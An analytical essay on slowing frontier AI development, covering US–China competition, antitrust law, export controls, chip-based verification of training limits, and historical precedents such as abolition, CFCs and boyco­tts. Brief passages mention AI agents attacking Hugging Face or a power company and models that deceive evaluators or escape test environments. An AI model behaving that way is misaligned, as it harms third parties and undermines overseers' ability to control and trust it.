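The first row applies if rivals keep their pace and do not learn from the leader's models. Rivals might slow down out of caution or because they have less to copy. The second row would apply if half of a rival's progress came from copying the leader's newest models and the leader released none during the wait. The third row applies to a rival that uses the leader's absence to win customers and investors.

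ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China, because Chinese companies learn by copying American models. If American companies released new models six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy them, and the gap might hardly change. But a later release doesn't slow development inside the company. Amodei's waiting period would restrict research but not sales, so a rival could buy access to the new model and use it for its own research while the company that built it waited. Companies can forbid this in their terms of service, but ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude.

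The table also assumes that a developer gets nothing done while it waits, but it could keep working with its previous model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, the wait delays the developer by

75 × (1 − 1/s) days.

If a new model speeds up research by 10 percent, the delay is about 7 days, so a three-month lead would last 13 generations. The delay is 37.5 days if the model doubles the speed of research, and 67.5 days if it makes research ten times as fast. METR thought AI assistance explained much of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, but several models contributed to that doubling, so each probably sped up research by much less than a factor of two. The figures in the table are therefore too pessimistic for now, but they would become roughly right if AI came to do most of the research.

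American developers can't delay for longer in total than their lead over China without losing that lead, which is 6 to 12 months on Amodei's figures. He has written that slowing down by "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The lead is too short for that, so his plan requires the United States either to extend it or to get China to slow down as well.

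### What American rivals may agree

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without asking whether it did any good, because such agreements raise prices. A joint limit on AI training could look like an agreement to limit output.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement to slow down AI development from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The case for pacing AI closely resembles the society's argument.

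Antitrust law allows companies to share safety research, develop common tests, and lobby together for legislation. Each can also copy a rival's public decision, as long as it decides independently. OpenAI, for example, did not need an agreement with Anthropic to follow it in promising embedded evaluators. This supports Altman's statement, reported by the Associated Press, that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

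But companies are least likely to take the steps that cost them the most without a promise from their rivals. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Either would allow an agreement without requiring any company to join. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to slow down and Meta or xAI did not, the first three would face much the same problem as a company slowing down alone.

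A federal law would bind the unwilling companies too. It would also mostly remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other. Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour a narrower rule. The government would set thresholds in advance for when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that pacing is worth its downsides, and they warn that badly designed regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

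An American law could set conditions for foreign models sold in the United States, but it could not stop a Chinese company from training one.

### China's response

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the calls to slow down. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Mint. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Guo was responding to how Americans had framed the issue, not taking a position on any particular mechanism.

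An editorial in the state-run *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI through technological barriers. The newspaper then interviewed Chinese experts who saw little difference between the American companies that wanted to slow down and the officials who didn't, since both wanted to stay ahead of China (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). One of them, telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running."

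This suspicion resembles the French and American belief that Britain used its patrols against slavers to control the seas. It has a better basis, because Amodei's plan openly combines slower development with tighter limits on China's access to chips. Ma's prediction was partly wrong, since Anthropic and OpenAI did hold back some work, but a Chinese official has no way to confirm that.

Chinese companies also have less reason to worry about their own speed. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, explains that they have less computing capacity and think AI is a long way from rapidly improving itself. They are trying to move faster to catch up. The government has been more concerned that AI could produce political deepfakes, make people emotionally dependent on chatbots or cause unrest.

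At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, senior Chinese advisers rejected the newest American essays calling for slower frontier AI research. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, as saying "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace instead of a few chief executives. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was more cautious, warning that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set for it.

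Gao did accept one kind of restriction, on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which is close to what worries Amodei. A Chinese national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists similar dangers, including AI that improves itself, models that deceive their evaluators, and models that break out of test environments. Under the framework, which isn't binding, developers should check safety during training.

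China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind such a service, but no outside evaluator has a continuing right to watch a model being built. The rules are therefore weakest for models that companies use only for their own research, the case Amodei's waiting period is meant to cover.

Events may have changed Chinese views more than American arguments have. Chan reports that Chinese state media widely covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and that officials noted what Anthropic's Mythos could do in a cyberattack. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July. These fears give China a reason to want American models controlled and some reason to worry about its own models.

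### What came of the Trump–Xi meeting

Just before Xi's late-September state visit to the White House, his first in more than ten years, the United States and China agreed to open a regular dialogue on AI. The United States also proposed that each side notify the other of certain AI incidents that affect national security. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps toward establishing an incident hotline with China.

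A hotline could help in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But neither the hotline nor the dialogue limits what a company may build.

The dialogue could still help the two governments prepare for limits. The Institute for Progress recommends using it to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Zhao expects the easiest subjects to be incident reports, agents that nobody can control, and misuse by criminals or terrorists, because the two governments' interests overlap on these. The American government would also have to want a limit on speed before negotiating one. In September Trump called the fear that AI would take over a "hoax".

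### Chip export controls

The United States can impose export controls without China's agreement, and they already seem to be slowing Chinese companies down. These companies had been getting around the controls by renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but the American government has now tightened the rules on such rentals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, has postponed releases as a result. The article says China's lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine.

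China's own chips can't yet replace Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT reaches 2 petaflops, or 2 million billion operations a second, in low-precision arithmetic, while Nvidia's Rubin reaches 35 to 50. China would need roughly 20 of the Huawei chips to match one Rubin on this measure, along with the electricity and networking to run them.

Controls on chips achieve less if Chinese companies can copy the finished models. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says testers who tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning used to succeed 54 percent of the time and now succeed less than 1 percent of the time. Both companies are describing their own products, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see a coding agent's actions even if its reasoning is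 hidden, and a rival can train on those actions.

Amodei and Mowshowitz both support three bills on chip exports. Anthropic calls computing capacity the most important ingredient of frontier models and wants democracies to protect their lead in it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, because the best Chinese models are free to download and much cheaper to run than its own.

In the payoff example at the start, export controls lower the 60 that a leader would lose to rivals. If the controls extend the American lead by a month, American companies could spend that month on safety. But nothing requires them to, and if they carry on at full speed, the controls only widen the gap. The controls also don't make Chinese developers more careful, and a company with too few chips may cut safety testing first.

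In a negotiation, the United States could offer to relax the controls in return for a limit that it can verify. Fist and colleagues see a longer lead partly as a source of this kind of leverage. Amodei, however, wants to keep the controls while the two countries talk, which would leave American negotiators with less to offer.

### Checking a limit through the hardware

Neither government would trust the other's word on AI, so any mutual limit needs verification. Tracking chips is a promising first step because frontier training takes huge numbers of them running together for weeks, and only a few companies make suitable ones.

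Under one proposal, each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of its training runs, and they would check fingerprints from a random sample of chips against that record. Suppose a country secretly devoted 1 percent of its chips to a forbidden run and inspectors sampled 300. The chance of picking at least one of the guilty chips would be

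1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

The calculation works only if inspectors know about all the chips. A government could keep smuggled or secretly manufactured ones out of the sample. It would also own the hardware and have plenty of time to tamper with it, so the fingerprints would have to be very hard to forge.

Inspectors would also need to know what to look for. Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity would give them a number to check. But Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason, so a perplexity limit set in 2023 would have missed most of it.

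A waiting period would be even harder to verify from the hardware, because the same chips running the same model might be serving customers or designing its successor. Evaluators embedded in the companies would have to check what the model was working on. China would have to admit these evaluators to its companies, and the United States would have to let China confirm what they found in American ones, but neither country has offered to do so.

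### Reciprocal limits

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, like helping someone make a biological weapon. An agreement to test models for such risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side able to deter the other.

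The missile treaties had two advantages that a limit on the pace of AI development would lack. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and the two arsenals were roughly comparable when the first such agreement was signed in 1972, so a cap did not leave either country clearly behind.

Who gains from a limit on AI development would depend largely on the form of the limit. If the United States and China both waited 75 days between model generations, China would stay about as far behind as it is now. Under a fixed ceiling on capability, American companies would reach the ceiling first and stop, and Chinese companies would catch up some months later. China therefore has reason to reject equal waiting times, and the United States has reason to reject a ceiling. Amodei argues that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up "relatively little strategic advantage", but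 this is true mainly for the leading country. China would probably want something in return for staying behind, and it wants chips most.

A conditional commitment avoids this bargaining because it requires nothing until the other side acts. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses Anthropic's promise of June 2026 for this reason, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". That is too harsh if other developers might accept, but the remarks in Hong Kong suggest that Chinese ones won't soon. Amodei's easier agreements are much more likely, because a ban on helping terrorists wouldn't weaken either country's position.

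### A treaty begun by smaller powers

Countries without frontier AI companies also bear the risk, and they could start a treaty without waiting for the United States or China. The best-known precedent is the ban on anti-personnel landmines. Talks that included the great powers had stalled, so in October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a complete ban. A coalition of campaign groups pressed governments to sign, and 122 did so in December 1997.

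The treaty banning landmines gained more than 160 members, and they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Even so, the treaty made mines so disreputable that the United States hardly used them in the treaty's first two decades.

The great powers' absence from the treaty mattered more once countries felt threatened by one of them. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which it used mines heavily, five countries that border Russia decided they could not do without mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five had been willing to accept the ban without Russia while they felt safe.

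An AI treaty without the United States and China would have a more basic weakness, because it would cover hardly any frontier development. By Epoch AI's index, American companies built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. By contrast, a landmine treaty among smaller countries could prevent much of the harm, because many of the armies that laid mines, and most of the victims, were in those countries.

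Some smaller countries control things that frontier developers need. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea supplies much of their memory. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea sold only to countries that accepted a common limit, the restriction would work much like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban and would affect both American and Chinese companies. They are unlikely to try, because Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection and all three earn a great deal from these sales.

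Efforts so far have been much milder. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The landmine treaty also lacked the great powers, but unlike the Paris Call, it imposed a ban on a fixed schedule.

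Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Axworthy's deadline was about as short, but he could get a useful treaty without the governments that objected, while Guterres needs the two governments that have so far agreed only to talk. Smaller countries could help in the meantime by developing verification methods. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes work on this together. Both powers might find it easier to accept tools that neither had built.

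## What the successful cases share and where the others broke down

The slave trade has two rows in this table because Britain first gave up its own trade under pressure and then pressed other states to give up theirs.

| Case | Who pressed | Main lever | What the leader lost | Substitute | What bound rivals | Could anyone check? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's slave trade, to 1807 | Religious reformers, petitioners, finally a government | Votes in Parliament | Its half of the Atlantic slave trade, later much of the sugar market | No | Nothing at first | Partly; some traders used foreign flags | Yes |
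| Other states' slave trades, 1807–1867 | Britain | Treaties, payments, warships | 0.05 percent of Britain's national income a year, and about 5,000 lives | No | Search treaties and force | Only by boarding ships | Yes |
| CFCs | Scientists, consumers, American regulators | Threat of American rules, then a treaty | About 2 percent of DuPont's sales | Known, but too expensive before a ban | Treaty with trade limits and a fund | Yes, from the air | Yes, despite illegal production in China |
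| Foreign bribery | Regulators, reporters, senators | American law | Contracts abroad | No | Treaty and American prosecutions | Rarely | Until enforcement weakened in 2025 |
| Amazon soy | Campaigners, restaurants, supermarkets | Customer demands | Very little | Yes, old pasture | Joint promise | Yes, by satellite | Until January 2026 |
| Project Maven | Google's employees | Threat of resignations | A contract worth $15 million at first | None needed | Nothing | Mostly from inside | The pledge on weapons lasted under seven years |
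| Frontier AI, to 2026 | Protesters, employees, some company heads | Publicity and incidents | Some weeks of training and one cancelled model | Existing models, for a while | Nothing yet | Hardly | Too early to tell |

Total harm fell most clearly in the cases of the slave trade, CFCs and Amazon soy, where restrictions eventually bound most of the dominant actor's competitors too. When Google left Project Maven, its competitors were still free to take the work, and the project grew.

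### Moral campaigning on its own

British abolitionists needed a sympathetic ministry and a weakened France as well as a moral case. Google's employees needed less help because losing the contract would do the company little harm.

The foreign slave trades are the clearest evidence that moral campaigning is not enough. The European powers condemned the trade in 1815, but it continued for decades. Brazilian planters had no reason to care what British voters thought. American campaigners who want to slow AI have a similar difficulty with developers in China.

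Kaufmann and Pape suspect that concern for foreigners is almost never strong enough to make a society accept large sacrifices. They expect a society to make such sacrifices for a moral cause mainly when the cause is part of a programme of reform at home. Weak concern for foreigners is a smaller obstacle for the AI campaign, because the people it asks to make sacrifices are among those it says are in danger.

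### A cheap substitute

A leader can abandon a profitable practice without a substitute that makes stopping cheap, as the soy traders had. Britain is the clearest example, since it had no substitute when it abolished its slave trade in 1807 and bore the losses for sixty years. With CFCs, the restrictions came first and made the substitutes worth selling.

The claim does hold in a narrower form, since no company in the table agreed to give up a large part of its business. CFCs, soy from newly cleared land and Project Maven were all minor for the companies involved. A frontier AI company that stopped building new models would give up the work its investors are mainly paying for. Britain did accept a large loss, but a state can spread the cost over its whole population and doesn't go bankrupt when customers leave.

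### Leaders that turn on their rivals

Britain after 1807, DuPont after the aerosol ban and American companies after 1977 all came to want their rivals to face the same restrictions they did. Google fits this pattern least well because its principles applied only to itself.

A former leader in a harmful practice seems to become an enforcer when it keeps losing business to rivals and has some power over them. Google had lost too little to care much who replaced it, and it had no power over Palantir. The United States in the nineteenth century had more power but little motive to act against other countries' slave trades, since most of its own planters did not need to import enslaved people. Even a country with both motive and power can change its mind, as the United States did over bribery in 2025.

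### Promises and laws

Most of the voluntary promises ended when competition or politics changed. This happened to Google's pledge on weapons and, according to Anthropic's critics, to that company's original promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

The soy agreement fits this pattern least well, although it collapsed too. It lasted nearly twenty years despite competition and one hostile president, and collapsed only after a state began punishing companies for belonging to it.

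Laws can fail in the same way. How long a limit lasts depends less on whether it is voluntary than on how many parties must agree to undo it. One company can drop a pledge and one president can pause prosecutions, but no single government can lift the CFC ban for other countries.

### Boycotts and protests in larger samples

Brayden King has used larger samples to measure how often pressure works. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) examines American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and distinguishes the damage a boycott does to a company's finances, measured by its share price, from the damage media coverage does to its image.

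Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) describes a sample of 133 boycotts of 177 companies, all reported in at least one of five national newspapers. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* reports that 53 of 144 companies, or 37 percent, conceded in King's earlier study of the same period. The rate may be higher because it counts companies instead of boycotts. Both figures probably overstate how often boycotts succeed in general, since a boycott that no national newspaper mentions is less likely to worry its target.

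Many of the concessions were also small. Toyota withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called racist, and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. Burger King, accused of sponsoring indecent television, bought newspaper advertisements saying it supported traditional values. In *Keeping Up Appearances*, McDonnell and King found that companies respond to such campaigns with more socially minded activity, which can repair their image without changing the practice people objected to.

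On average, a target's share price fell by half a percent when a boycott began, and by a further 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. For a company worth $100 billion, three days of coverage would mean a loss of about $2.1 billion. Some of that loss may come from the underlying scandal, because reporters write most about companies that are already in trouble.

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies conceded more often when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. In the 2011 study, boycotts of highly admired companies drew more than four times as much coverage as boycotts of companies with no reputation ranking. This helps explain why McDonald's was a better target for the soy campaign than a grain trader few people had heard of.

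King and Sarah Soule did a similar study of 342 protests that *The New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. They compared the change in each company's share price with the change they would have expected from the movement of the whole market. For example, if a share that normally rises and falls with the market gains 1 percent while the market gains 2, the difference is −1 percent. Over 26 trading days around a protest, the average difference was about −1 percent. It shrank to −0.4 percent when they left out companies that had other big news in those weeks.

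According to BYU's summary of the findings, the target company's share price fell by a tenth of a percent for every paragraph in the newspaper's report of a protest. Neither the size of the protest nor a boycott made a measurable difference. If the same holds for Stop the AI Race, one long article would do more to lower a company's share price than another hundred marchers. But OpenAI put off its listing in 2026, so it has no shares on the market for investors to sell.

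Newer evidence suggests that shoppers hardly react. Danye Wang and two colleagues studied how store visits and card payments at more than 500 companies changed after bad news about a company's social or environmental conduct, using data from 2018 to 2020. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026) reports that stores often lost less than one visit a day. Visits almost always returned to normal within six weeks, and in many places new customers replaced those who stayed away.

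Wang's study measured reactions to news, whether or not anyone had organised a boycott, so it may understate the effect of a determined campaign. Wang mentions Target, whose sales fell after it reduced some of its merchandise under pressure from anti-LGBTQ groups and have not recovered. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, cites a 4.7 percent fall in sales after the campaigns against sweatshops in the 1990s. Still, most of the evidence suggests that boycotts work more by damaging a company's reputation than by reducing its sales. The boycott of ChatGPT fits this pattern well, since the number of users barely changed but OpenAI apologised and renegotiated.

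### Practices that became crimes everywhere

Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, asked how practices such as piracy, slavery and drug trafficking became crimes in most of the world. The reading notes *Nadelman* (2008) list the stages he found. At first, most societies accept the practice, and states often take part in it. Religious groups, lawyers and other reformers then redefine it as an evil and, next, campaign for every state to ban it. If they succeed, criminal laws and treaties follow. In some cases the practice almost disappears.

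The Atlantic slave trade went through all five stages. Foreign bribery reached the fourth, with laws against it in dozens of countries, but never came close to disappearing. The race to build frontier AI is somewhere between the second and third stages.

In Nadelmann's view, whether a practice nearly disappears depends mainly on how well police can suppress it, and new technology can change that. Drugs are hard to suppress because they are small and easy to hide, and buyers don't complain to the police. Frontier AI is a mixed case, because training a new model takes a huge data centre but the finished model is a file that a thief could copy. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues more generally that rules can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop it from spreading. If so, a limit on dangerous models would work best before anyone had built one.

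Nadelmann also found that global prohibitions usually mirror the criminal laws of the states that are dominant at the time. This suggests that campaigners have a better chance if they can win over the dominant state than if they try to act without it.

### Technologies that people chose not to build

Weapons and machines that nobody built are easy to forget, but Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes many of them. States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up death dust, a radiological weapon, and Soviet officials cancelled an early form of the internet. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study.

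Maas argues that people later assume abandoned technologies could never have worked, and so underestimate how often restraint is possible. People can also make the opposite mistake and see restraint where a technology was just less useful. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring. But batteries then stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, so many buyers may have chosen petrol cars because they were more useful.

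The research group AI Impacts looks for stricter cases, in which somebody had a large incentive to use a technology but held back out of concern for others. By October 2023, its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three cases the group had investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
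| Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the climate | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic |

These sums are enormous, but most of the benefit would have gone to the public. No company expected to earn trillions from cooling the climate, so nobody with that much at stake fought for it. AI developers, by contrast, expect to keep a good share of the value they create. The nuclear programmes are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the two dominant nuclear states, the United States and the Soviet Union, kept their weapons.

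Maas is cautious about AI for related reasons. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Several companies compete to build frontier AI, and they sell each generation of models while they build the next.

### What earlier movements can teach the AI campaign

Sceptics often compare AI with electricity or the printing press, which nobody held back for long. Supporters of protest compare it with technologies that had similar financial backing and raised similar fears. In 2021 a Harvard team called off a geoengineering test flight in northern Sweden after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people. European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s despite heavy lobbying. Germany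 extended the life of its nuclear plants in 2010 but reversed the decision the next year, after the Fukushima accident and mass protests.

The main objection is that those industries had less money for lobbying and mattered less to governments competing with other countries. The difference in money is smaller than it seems, because Germany's extension was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to the power companies, and they still lost. But Anthropic raised a similar amount in a single share sale, and it is only one of several developers.

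The objection about strategic value is stronger. Germany could replace nuclear power with other fuels and imported electricity without handing a rival a military advantage. European limits on modified crops did not stop other countries from growing them. American farmers grow more than 70 million hectares, compared with about 0.1 million in Europe. That was a success for people who mainly wanted to keep the crops out of European fields, but people who fear an AI catastrophe would still face the danger if other developers replaced the ones that stopped.

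Nuclear arms control is a closer match, because it involved dominant states and a technology they considered vital. In the 1980s a mass movement called for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and President Reagan softened his rhetoric and later agreed with the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of missiles. Protest probably encouraged him. But the treaty also depended on a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a deal, so the episode is better evidence for mutual limits than for protest alone. Both sides also kept thousands of other warheads.

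An earlier attempt at nuclear control failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and the Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections while the United States still had its monopoly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons researchers have drawn from the Baruch Plan. One is that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage, which is China's complaint about Amodei's plan. Another is that a powerful new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, even if most fail.

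*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a way to pause AI training worldwide, modeled on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. It argues that voluntary measures will not be enough because the incentives to break them are too strong. The treaties show what inspections could look like, but not how to get a leading state to accept them.

Some advice for campaigners is based on even less evidence. Anthis and Anthis conclude from British antislavery that dramatic protests may not work before a cause has broad support, and that campaigners should present small reforms as steps towards ending the whole practice. But according to Brown, most British abolitionists did not present their ban on the slave trade as a step towards ending slavery, and they won the ban. Anthis and Anthis admit that historians disagree about important parts of this history and that their lessons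 need support from other evidence.

### How much a few cases can prove

The British case disproves the claim that a leader needs a cheap substitute, since one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that something is always necessary or always sufficient. But we can't tell how often a method works from a few chosen successes.

To learn whether a campaign is more likely to succeed when the target has a substitute for the practice, one has to count the failures as well as the successes. In a hypothetical set of 100 campaigns, the target has a substitute in 60, and 15 of those succeed. It has none in the other 40, and 10 of those succeed. The success rate is 25 percent either way, so the substitute makes no difference. But someone who studied only the 25 successes would find a substitute in 15 of them and might well call it the key to success.

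Estimates of what protest achieved have a related problem. The effect of a protest is

P(change with protest) − P(change without protest).

Suppose a government had a 30 percent chance of banning something without protests and a 40 percent chance with them. The protests added 10 percentage points. Someone looking back after the ban could easily treat the 40 percent as 100, because the ban did happen, and credit the protests with 70 points. Some supporters of AI protests have published estimates of this kind for past movements, based on a few hours' reading about each. Even with the right formula, both probabilities are guesses.

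The cases are also not independent. British abolition influenced campaigns in other countries, so those campaigns do not fully count as separate tests of the same methods. Within each case, several causes were present at once. DuPont changed its position in 1986, when the science, the threat of regulation and the prospect of new profits all increasingly favored the change, so we cannot test whether it would have done so without one of them. Busby, in *Moral Movements and Foreign Policy*, warns against crediting a movement's success to its boldest protests, because that does not explain why similar campaigns fail elsewhere.

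Kaufmann and Pape point out that most research on moral campaigns covers demands that require little sacrifice, and that what produces small concessions may not produce large ones. This matters especially for AI. King's boycotts mostly sought small concessions. They are good evidence that a campaign could get an AI company to change an advertisement or perhaps a contract, but weak evidence that it could get one to stop training its next model.
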